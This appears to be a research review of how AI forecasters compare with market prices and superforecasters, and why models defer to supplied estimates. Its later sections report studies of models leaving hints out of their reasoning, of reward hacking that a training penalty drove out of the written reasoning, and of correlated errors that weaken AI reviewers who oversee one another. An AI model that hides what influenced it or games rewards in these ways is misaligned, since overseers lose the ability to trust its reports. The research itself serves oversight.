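The simplest measure is the *score difference*, the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions. A positive difference means the forecaster beat the price. Ranking forecasters by score difference gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, because the price's score is the same for everyone who answered those questions.

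In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) confirmed the title's claim on 25 ForecastBench rounds. In the July 2024 round, the price had a Brier score of 0.069 (lower is better) and beat all 130 model configurations. The best configuration, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 were given the price. Ranking the configurations by score difference put the most successful price-followers first, as ranking by Brier score had.

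The score difference also misses forecasters who lose to the price but still have something to contribute, like the model in the earnings example.

A *regression weight* can show whether a forecast adds anything to the market price. The researcher converts both to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fits a formula that uses them together to predict outcomes. If the forecast gets a positive weight alongside the price, it contains useful information that the price lacks. This is the same idea as the best weight on one's own view, but estimated from data.

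The estimated regression weight is often too noisy to use. When Vaticinus Research split the questions into random halves and ranked the configurations on each half, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.22 by regression weight, compared with 0.87 by Brier score. The weight is especially uncertain when a forecast stays close to the price, because the regression then has little basis for separating their effects.

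The *gain in log-likelihood* avoids dividing the credit. It measures how much better the formula fits the outcomes when it includes the forecast as well as the price:

added information = [*LL*(price and forecast) − *LL*(price alone)] / *N*.

Here *N* is the number of questions, and *LL* is the sum, in *nats*, of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gave to what happened. If the price alone gives 60% to the eventual outcome and the combination gives 66%, the gain on that question is ln(0.66 / 0.60), or about 0.095 nats. A gain of 0.001 nats would be a rise from 60% to 60.06%.

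For a single configuration, this measure is even noisier than the regression weight, with a correlation of 0.09 between halves. Vaticinus Research therefore used the measure only for groups, pooling thousands of forecasts.

### Models compared with superforecasters

The preprint covers 370,972 forecasts made between July 2024 and May 2026. On average, the models added about 0.001 nats to the price. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added about 0.09 nats. The models' contribution did not grow over the two years, even though the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations.

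Both averages include a correction, because adding even a random second number to the formula improves its fit to past data. With *N* questions, the expected gain from a useless forecast is about 1/(2*N*) nats, which is 0.002 for a model with 250 questions and 0.018 for a superforecaster with 28. Subtracting this expected gain reduced the models' average from 0.0046 to 0.0012 nats and the superforecasters' from 0.109 to 0.091.

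The result for the models is well supported, because their contribution was again about zero when Vaticinus Research fitted the formula on half of one round's questions and tested it on the other half. The human sample, 23 superforecasters who answered 56 different questions between them, is too small for that check, and the correction is reliable only for large samples. On those 56 questions, the superforecasters led the models by 0.087 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.177. The humans' contribution could be much smaller than the headline figure.

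Timing may also explain part of it. The preprint's reference price appears to be the shown price, which was ten days old when the forecasts were due. On the 56 questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.131, compared with 0.087 for the superforecasters' median. Dominus used the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round and got 0.100 for the market and 0.083 for the superforecasters, so their lead over the newer price was less than half as large. Some of what the superforecasters added to the older price was probably news from those ten days, which most of the models could not read.

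Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, so it could benefit commercially from its conclusion that larger models alone add nothing, while systems that do research might. However, the forecasts are public and the preprint comes with its code, so others can check the calculations.

Vaticinus Research also examined 46 configurations that the institute had run both with and without the price. Seeing the price moved the forecasts closer to it and improved the Brier score for all 17 underlying models. It barely changed their added information, which was near zero in both conditions. Since even the forecasts made without the price contained almost nothing that the market lacked, copying the price is the best answer available to such models.

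### A system that improved on liquid markets

The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives a more favourable result. Its ten agents, based on OpenAI's o3 model, search the news and forecast independently. A supervising agent then investigates their disagreements, and a final step moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

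Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 actively traded markets in politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But a weighted average of the two, with 33% on the system and 67% on the market, scored 0.106, better than either alone. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight was 12% to 47%.

By the earlier formula for the best weight, a weight of one third implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the system's errors and the market's. The system was often wrong when the market was, but its forecasts still added information to the price. At a correlation of about 0.94, they would have added none, and the best weight would have been zero.

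The improvement of about 0.005 has no exact equivalent in nats, but if the blended forecasts were well calibrated, it would be roughly 0.01 to 0.02 nats. That is far more than Vaticinus Research found for models and well below its estimate for superforecasters.

The gain may be smaller than it looks. The 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 events, so they are not independent tests. The blend also used the uncorrected market price, whereas Vaticinus Research used a formula that could first correct the price for systematic bias. If prices were too close to 50%, for example, a system could improve the blend by moving its forecasts further from 50%, without any new information about the events.

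The gain could also come from hindsight, because the system searched for news about events that had already ended. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information. They found that removing suspect answers hardly changed the score on ForecastBench, but that check did not cover the liquid markets. Such leaks can make scores misleading. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b appeared to beat the price on the liquid markets with a score of 0.108, but 17% of its searches had revealed later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

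### Do research tools explain the difference?

Most of the models in the Vaticinus preprint could not search for news, while the AIA Forecaster could. This is a plausible reason for the different results, since a model with only its training data and the price has few sources of information that traders lack.

The best evidence comes from Alur and colleagues, who ran their forecaster on the 76 ForecastBench market questions with and without search, and with and without the market price.

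| Information available | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, no model | 0.096 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |

The model did worse than the price alone when it had the price but no search. It did considerably better when it had both. A blend of the price and the forecast made with both gave that forecast 87% of the weight, but the confidence interval ran from 42% to 100%. The sample is small, and many of the events had already happened when the model searched.

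Alur and colleagues avoided hindsight by testing the system on live markets in August 2025. They withheld the price and blocked the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market scored 0.111. Search was therefore essential, but 64 markets were too few to show that the system was better than the price. Alur and colleagues did not report how well a blend of its forecasts and the price would have done.

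Vaticinus Research looked for the same effect among the systems that outside teams entered in ForecastBench, many of which used research tools. These systems added 0.004 nats on average, compared with 0.0012 for the institute's own models. But the advantage almost disappeared when the best round was excluded, and some of the systems searched the live web, which raises the risk of leaks. The preprint presents the idea that research contributed to the advantage only as a hypothesis.

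Search clearly makes AI forecasts more accurate. The evidence that it also lets them add information beyond the market price is promising but weaker, because no study here measured that added information for the same system with and without search on events that were still unresolved. A search may also turn up the current market price, which would improve the system's score without telling the user anything new.

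### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first AI system the institute named as ranking above the superforecasters on market questions.

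The test gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others, so the data were compatible with equal accuracy but also with moderate differences in either direction. "Indistinguishable" is therefore a weaker claim than "equal". The institute acknowledged this and described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Eight days later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it benefits if they remain better than AI. It objected that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mainly require looking up data.

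The objection to the old baseline is fair, and the institute lists it among its caveats. AI systems in 2026 answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on each group's results against the market and assumes that the market was about as hard to beat in both years. The superforecasters' results also come from only 57 resolved market questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had been given an unusually easy or hard mix of questions and found almost no effect. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

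The published index can exaggerate changes over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The index fell because *C* rose as harder questions entered the pool.

Good Judgment's remaining objection was that nobody had explored whether the top systems were copying the market prices in their prompts. It pointed out that forecasts from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The institute had reported that correlation itself, in the autumn 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues, and had concluded that several models were simply copying the price. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

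GPT-4.5 was not one of the systems in the July 2026 claim, so its correlation is weak evidence about them. Copying alone also can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, because a system that submitted the market price it was shown would score 70.9, and one that looked up the price on the due date would score 72.3. Cassi may well use market prices, but unless it was lucky, it also adds something to them.

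### Why resembling the price doesn't prove copying

Forecasts correlate highly with market prices even when the two often disagree, so a correlation of 0.994 is not proof of copying. Suppose prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across questions, and a forecaster's answers typically differ from them by ten points, in directions unrelated to the price. The correlation is still 35 / √(35² + 10²) = 0.96. A correlation of 0.994 would mean typical differences of about four points.

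Many ForecastBench questions have an obvious answer. In half of the market questions, the price is within five points of 0% or 100%. On such a question, two well-informed forecasters might both say 1% without having seen the price. Dominus found that leading entries came within half a point of the price as much as 67% of the time, but some of those matches would have occurred without copying.

The evidence that GPT-4.5 used the market price is stronger than the correlation alone suggests. The price was in its prompt, it had no access to news, and ForecastBench's models do little better than 50% on market questions when they don't see the price. It is hard to explain how such a model could match the market so closely without using the price. This argument doesn't work for a system that can search, because it might reach the market's figure by reading the same news as the traders.

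Even when a system does use the price, we can't tell from a forecast close to it whether the system just echoed the price or had good reason to defer to it. The superforecaster who thought 36% was about right would look the same in the data as someone who had copied the price. Training that rewards accuracy could encourage either behaviour.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system did no better than the market at predicting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Such an explanation is more direct evidence of dependence than a correlation, although a model's stated reasons may be incomplete.

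Running each system with and without the market price, while blocking other ways for it to get the price, would be much more informative. The institute has such paired runs for its own models but not for the outside systems at the top of the leaderboard, so Good Judgment is right that those systems' use of the price remains largely unexplored.

### The Metaculus results

The Metaculus Cup, one of two kinds of Metaculus contest often cited alongside ForecastBench, is open to both people and AI systems. AFP reported in October 2026, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI systems had taken the top two places. No AI had won the Cup before. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that bots run by Metaculus finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd in three Cups between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

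*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while the summer Cup was still running, was more cautious and compared such results to exhibition matches, even though de Neufville worked with a company that makes AI forecasters.

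Entrants in the Cup could probably see the crowd's forecast for part of the time. A Metaculus question about the summer Cup carried a notice that the crowd forecast would be revealed the following week, which suggests that the site hides it at first. If the Cup's own questions worked the same way, entrants could then have revised their forecasts towards the crowd's, and those revisions would have affected their scores because Metaculus averages Cup scores over time. A crowd's average usually beats most of its members, so following it could lift an entrant well up the table. The top two places are therefore weak evidence of independent judgment, though they are good evidence of accuracy.

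The other contest, FutureEval, compares bots with professional forecasters under tighter conditions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

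In the spring contest, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, and it presumably did the same in the summer. Metaculus prompted its own bots with the question, some background, a news summary and the date, but no crowd forecast. But none of those bots reached the top ten in the spring. The winner, an outside team's bot called GreeneiBot2, used several search services, which could have found a market price for the same event.

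The bots' tie with the professionals is therefore better evidence of independent forecasting than their success in the Cup, but the bots' forecasts were not strictly blind. The tie also does not show how much the bots would add to a market price. To measure that, Metaculus would need to record the price of a matching market when each bot answered, then test whether the bot's forecast improved on it.

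## Why do models follow supplied estimates, and do they say so?

A forecasting model that repeats the market price may be doing what its training rewarded. It may also have learned to agree with people, or it may lack confidence in its own answer or respond to any number in its prompt. Several of these causes can operate at once, and the evidence for each comes from different models and tasks.

### What a reward for accuracy favours

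Developers often train forecasters by reinforcement learning. The model makes forecasts, receives a score when the outcomes are known, and becomes more likely to make forecasts like those that scored well. The score is usually *strictly proper*, like the Brier score, meaning that only the correct probability gives the best expected result. *AlphaBet* (2026) applies this to forecasting agents, for which the correct probability is the one justified by everything in the model's context. So if the prompt contains the market price, the best forecast takes it into account.

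Let *q* be the probability that everything in the prompt justifies, and *p* the model's forecast. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The model can change only the second term. Suppose the price is 30% and the model's own evidence justifies 33%. Copying the price then worsens the expected score by 0.03² = 0.0009 per question, which is tiny compared with the effect of chance. Forecasting 33% instead of 30% improves the score by 0.041 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.019 if it doesn't. The expected benefit would reach twice its standard error only after about 3,900 independent questions. If the model had no evidence and moved ten points from the price in a random direction, about 340 questions would reveal the harm by the same standard. Training therefore discourages careless departures from the price much sooner than it encourages small, well-founded ones.

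A visible price also reduces the reward for research. In this example, the research that justified 33% earns 0.0009. Without the price, the same research might move the model's estimate from 50% to 35%, which would earn 0.0225 (0.15²), 25 times as much. This is another reason to hide the price during training, as Afifi and colleagues did.

Deference learned in this way may be entirely justified. *AlphaBet* distinguishes an *information gap*, where the model missed available evidence, from a *reporting gap*, where its forecast differs from what its evidence justifies. A model that finds nothing useful and returns the price has only an information gap, but if it finds good evidence and still returns the price, it has a reporting gap, which is herding in the narrow sense.

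Some training methods directly reward closeness to the market price. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Halawi and colleagues that counted forecasts between 60% and 75% as correct when the market stood at 60% and the event happened. The paper also suggests combining a reward based on the outcome with a penalty for distance from the market price. It warns that a model trained only to match the market will have difficulty beating it.

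The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody appears to have published a test that trains the same forecaster with and without the price in its prompt. The theory also describes the best possible result of training, which a real training run may not reach. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that proper scores all favour the same forecast in theory but can give different learning signals when training is limited.

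Models can also copy a supplied number without any such reward. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), small models set prices against a rival in a simulated market. Before it had received any training or reward in the game, Qwen3-0.6B typically charged 8.60 and almost never 1.34. When its prompt included the line "Reference price: 1.34.", it opened at exactly that price 51% of the time. The model is very small, and it may have taken "reference price" as a suggestion about what to charge.

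### Preference training and shared errors

Chatbots also go through *preference training*. People, or a model that stands in for them, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. If the judges favour answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants trained on human feedback consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested.

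Testing a model before and after a stage of training shows more about that stage's effect than testing only the finished assistant. Owusu and colleagues did this for *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They put irrelevant slot-machine numbers before factual questions and measured the gap between a model's average answers after a low and a high number, as a share of the range of options. The gap rose from 0.25 before tuning to 0.34 after it for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.08 to 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning usually has several parts, so even the increase for Qwen can't be attributed to preference training alone.

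In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) isolated the preference stage by comparing versions of the Tulu 3 models saved before and after *direct preference optimization*. This common method raises the probability of preferred answers while limiting how much the model changes from its earlier version. The models chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions designed around common misconceptions.

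| Tulu 3 model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

These are correlations between copies of the same model. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, ten copies of the larger model were equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters before the preference stage and 1.3 after it. But the accuracy of a single copy rose by ten points, so anyone who used only one was better off.

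Begin and colleagues also built a prediction market in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded in turn, each seeing the current price. A market of ten traders chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single model. That difference is within the margin of error, but markets with up to 40 traders did no better.

The correlation may have risen because the model's answers became less random, which would be less worrying than a new shared bias. Copies of one model make more similar errors when their answers are less random. When Begin and colleagues lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls this randomness, from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation between copies of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.54 to 0.85, with no new training and little change in accuracy. Preference training also narrows the range of answers a model gives, so it could raise the correlation in the same way.

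Whether preference training makes different models err alike matters more to a user who consults several companies' models. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from four families, but they tested only finished models, so there is no figure from before preference training to compare it with. Their result is therefore better evidence of how little ten copies of a model add to one than of why a model follows an estimate it is given.

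### Low confidence

Owusu and colleagues also summarise a 2026 study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models with low confidence were susceptible to irrelevant numbers even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong could resist them.

It is sensible to rely more on a real consensus when unsure, but confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. A model can abandon a correct answer because it is unsure, or keep a wrong one because it is confident, even when the supplied estimate would have corrected it.

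Simple arithmetic could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a number in the prompt always divides the odds of the correct answer against the suggested one by 2.7. A model that gave the correct answer a 55% probability would then give it 31% and switch to the suggested one. A model that gave it 99% would still give it 97% and keep its answer, even though its odds shifted by the same factor.

Measurements by Owusu and colleagues are consistent with this. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a high slot-machine number reduced those odds by a factor of about 1,200 (geometric mean) but moved the average answer by only a fifth of the range. A test of final answers alone can therefore miss a large change in the underlying probabilities.

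The contrast is sharpest in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, where gpt-oss-120B ignored the supplied number on familiar facts but gave answers close to it for invented quantities. Naming the anchoring effect in the prompt slightly increased the number's influence on answers about invented quantities. The experiment did not include questions on which the model had partial knowledge, although partial knowledge is usual in forecasting and valuation.

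### Tracing the influence inside a model

Confidence affects how far a model's answer moves, but it doesn't explain how a number in the prompt influences that answer. To investigate this, Owusu and colleagues used *circuit localization*, which searches a network for the parts responsible for a particular effect. They measured the effect as the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the option matching the slot-machine number.

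1. They ran the model on a prompt with the number and on a matching control prompt without it, and recorded the signals inside the network.
2. They ranked the connections between components by how much the signals differed and how strongly that difference affected the correct option's lead.
3. They kept the highest-ranked connections as they were in the control run, replaced the rest with signals from the run with the number, and measured how much of the lost lead returned.

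On a summary scale where 1 means complete recovery from very few connections, the best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97 in all four models. Methods that ranked whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. The influence therefore seems to travel along many specific connections rather than through a single "anchoring" component. But the set of connections isn't necessarily small, because a model would also score 0.95 if recovery rose steadily and became complete only when 10% of the connections were kept.

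Low and high numbers influenced each model through nearly the same layers. This influence was concentrated in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. Instruction tuning didn't change the general location, but it changed which connections mattered most, so a small set of connections found in the original model did not transfer reliably to the tuned one.

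Valencia-Clavijo examined the prompt rather than the network, dividing each prompt into four parts, one of them the number, and testing all 16 combinations. For every possible answer from 0% to 100%, he calculated how much adding the number changed the answer's log-probability, averaged over the combinations of the other parts. Across six models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, estimates mostly rose when the number was higher, but in some models the number's measured contribution didn't rise with them. This method may therefore fail to identify the number as the source of a shift in the answer, even when the shift is large.

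Both studies used models with at most about eight billion parameters. Their methods need access to a model's internal signals or exact probabilities, which outsiders rarely have for leading commercial models. Larger models may also show less of this effect, since Jhang found that random numbers barely changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Neither study traced a meaningful estimate, such as an analysts' average. If the same connections carried both an analysts' average and a slot-machine number, it would suggest that part of the apparent deference is an automatic response to numbers. Different connections would suggest that the model treats an informative source differently from an arbitrary one.

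### Does more reasoning help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether this makes them less biased by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models in four model families. The models made 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version designed to cause the bias, and Kraishan measured how far the answer moved between the two, as a fraction of the scale.

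In all four families, the reasoning model was at least as biased as the non-reasoning one. Reasoning models were more biased by 0.03 on average (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07), so the two kinds may well be equally biased.

Kraishan also varied the limit on reasoning from zero to 8,192 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process. The limits often failed to control how much the models wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Bias did not reliably fall with the amount of reasoning the models actually did, but the experiment provides little evidence about much longer reasoning.

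Only five of the 30 decisions tested the influence of a supplied number. All seven models moved towards it, by an average of 16% of the scale. Qwen3's reasoning version moved the least, at 11%, and Claude's non-reasoning version moved the most, at 20%. Five questions are too few to show that reasoning reduces anchoring, but these figures don't suggest that it makes anchoring worse.

The overall comparison also counts any movement as bias, including movement opposite to the usual human pattern. The largest movement in that direction was in questions about loss aversion, where people tend to give losses too much weight. Kraishan suggests the models may have chosen the option with the higher expected value. So part of the overall "bias" could be sound decision-making.

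In experiments on popularity cascades, where models can see what earlier choosers preferred, reasoning models were less swayed. In such a task, a model can work out that later choices may only repeat the first few, as with Banerjee's restaurants, and that the apparent majority is therefore weak evidence. An irrelevant number in a business decision comes with no such history to reason about, and the model may have no other way to arrive at a figure. In the earnings example, the model can reason about both sources by examining the filing and considering what the analysts probably know.

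Longer reasoning can also lead a model to agree. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026) studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had received incorrect suggestions from users. They generated more than 200,000 alternative continuations of the models' reasoning to find the sentences that committed a model to the user's view. Agreement built up gradually during the reasoning and was not settled by the prompt. Simple classifiers using the models' internal signals detected the committing sentences with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

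### Does the written reasoning admit the influence?

If a model wrote "I will go with the analysts' figure", a user could recognise an echo without running a paired experiment. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make such admissions by adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases in which the hint influenced the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length did not indicate that an explanation was complete. When further training rewarded the use of hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

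Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the models' reasoning as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate rose from 39% in the first study to 74.8% in the second, so the higher rates don't show that newer models are more likely to acknowledge hints. Young attributes the rise to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young also tried a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale words and used a panel of models only if it found none. The two methods give very different results for some hints.

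| Source of the hint | Reasoning relied on the hint (judge) | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the closest to a supplied estimate. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of cases the judge found that their reasoning did not present the opinion as the basis for the answer. A user reading such an explanation would know the model had seen the professor's opinion but might still think it had reached the same conclusion independently.

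The models disclosed even less in their final answers. A word search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so many may have answered without explaining. Users who see only the final answer usually don't learn about the hint.

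Unlike Young's hints, a good consensus usually points towards the right answer. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, they may be least likely to admit following a consensus when it helps them.

#### When the information comes from a search

An AI agent may find the consensus itself, through a search or another tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (August 2026) tested how the source of information affects whether models disclose its influence. They gave 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's political or ethical preferences, then asked questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees.

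The researchers placed identical text indicating a preference either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the preference, the reasoning of all 15 models was less likely to mention adapting to it when the text came from the tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. The reasoning also mentioned adapting less often when models had to infer the preference from material such as emails.

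These questions concerned opinions, so the models may have changed their answers only to suit the user. A forecasting model that finds a market price has a better reason to use it and might be more likely to mention it. Still, forecasting agents may fail to disclose a price they find by search, because it reaches them in the way that led to less disclosure in this study. Neither this study nor Young's included the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026.

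*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to reflect how it reached its answer when it needs the written steps to succeed. A model probably needs those steps to calculate earnings from a long filing. Copying $2.00 from the prompt requires no written steps, so the model can easily leave the copying out of its reasoning or present the number as the result of an analysis.

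#### Penalising the admission

If a developer tried to discourage copying by penalising a model whenever it wrote that it was following the consensus, the copying could become harder to detect. Google's experience with a different behaviour suggests this risk. That behaviour is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

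During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

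At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor. But anyone who judged the training by what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse. A developer who penalised a forecaster for writing "I will use the market price" could make the same mistake, unless they also compared its forecasts with and without the price.

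## Can AI reviewers check one another if they see one another's verdicts?

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of shortcuts is one form of *AI-assisted oversight*. Models produce more code and analysis than people can read, so other models grade it, review it or flag suspicious parts, and a person looks mainly at what they flagged. If the first reviewer misses a fault, the person depends on a second reviewer to find it. When the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict, that verdict is a supplied estimate, as the analysts' $2.00 was for the earnings model.

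### Two reviewers who each miss one fault in five

Suppose two reviewers check work that contains 1,000 faults, and each misses 20% of them. The first misses 200. If the second reviewer's errors are unrelated to the first's, it misses 20% of those 200, so 40 faults (4%) get past both.

Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict 60% of the time and otherwise judges for itself. It copies the verdict on 120 of the 200 faults the first reviewer missed, so it misses those too. It judges the other 80 for itself and misses 16. So 136 faults (13.6%) escape both reviewers, more than three times as many as before.

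The second reviewer still misses 20% of all faults, so testing each reviewer's accuracy separately would not reveal the problem. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and by the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the pair is equivalent to 1.25 independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers of this kind helps slowly. If each copied the first verdict 60% of the time, it would take six to do better than two independent reviewers.

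Copying can even look like an improvement, because it reduces false alarms. If each reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of sound work, and a flag from either one sends the work to a person, an independent pair sends 9.75% of sound work to that person, while the copying pair sends only 6.9%. The person notices fewer false alarms but never sees the faults both reviewers passed.

Reviewers can also miss the same faults without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose half the faults are easy, so that each reviewer misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but two reviewers working separately both miss 6.25%. If the second copies the first's verdict 60% of the time, that rises to 14.5%. Hiding the verdicts would prevent most of these joint misses, but not all.

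### Errors that models share without contact

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar trend, and found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. Both findings complicate oversight, because people would want the most accurate models as reviewers.

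A later analysis, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), attributes most of this overlap to the difficulty of the questions. Across 27,842 test items, the median chance-adjusted agreement between models was 0.498. After a further adjustment for each item's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. In a new test of ten models, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

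This result does not rule out a blind spot common to all models, because such adjustments usually estimate an item's difficulty from how many models fail it and would count the blind spot as difficulty. Whether overlap comes from difficulty or from shared blind spots also matters little to someone who relies on two reviewers. In the example with easy and hard faults, difficulty explains all of the overlap, and the pair still misses 6.25% of faults instead of the 4% expected if they missed faults independently. Zinner's other finding is more useful for choosing reviewers. Models that failed on the same items hardly ever grouped by developer, so using reviewers from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes.

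Agreement within a panel can therefore be misleading even when its members have never communicated. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams that wrote proposals with AI help, ten models from five families scored the proposals with the same rubric as human judges. The models' scores were consistent with one another and correlated at 0.61 with the human scores. Both panels' scores showed that AI access improved the proposals. The human scores also differed by 0.59 standard deviations between teams that had access early and teams that had it late, but the model scores showed no such difference (−0.08). An organisation that used only the model panel would have concluded from the agreement of ten models that timing did not matter.

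Reviewers may also fail together because they receive the same flawed material. Zinner's *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026) gave eight AI systems corrupted records to repair. In one condition all eight received the same corrupted version, and in the other each received its own. The average failure rate was similar, at 59.2% with separate versions and 59.9% with a shared one, but the proportion of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

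### Eight models review the same papers

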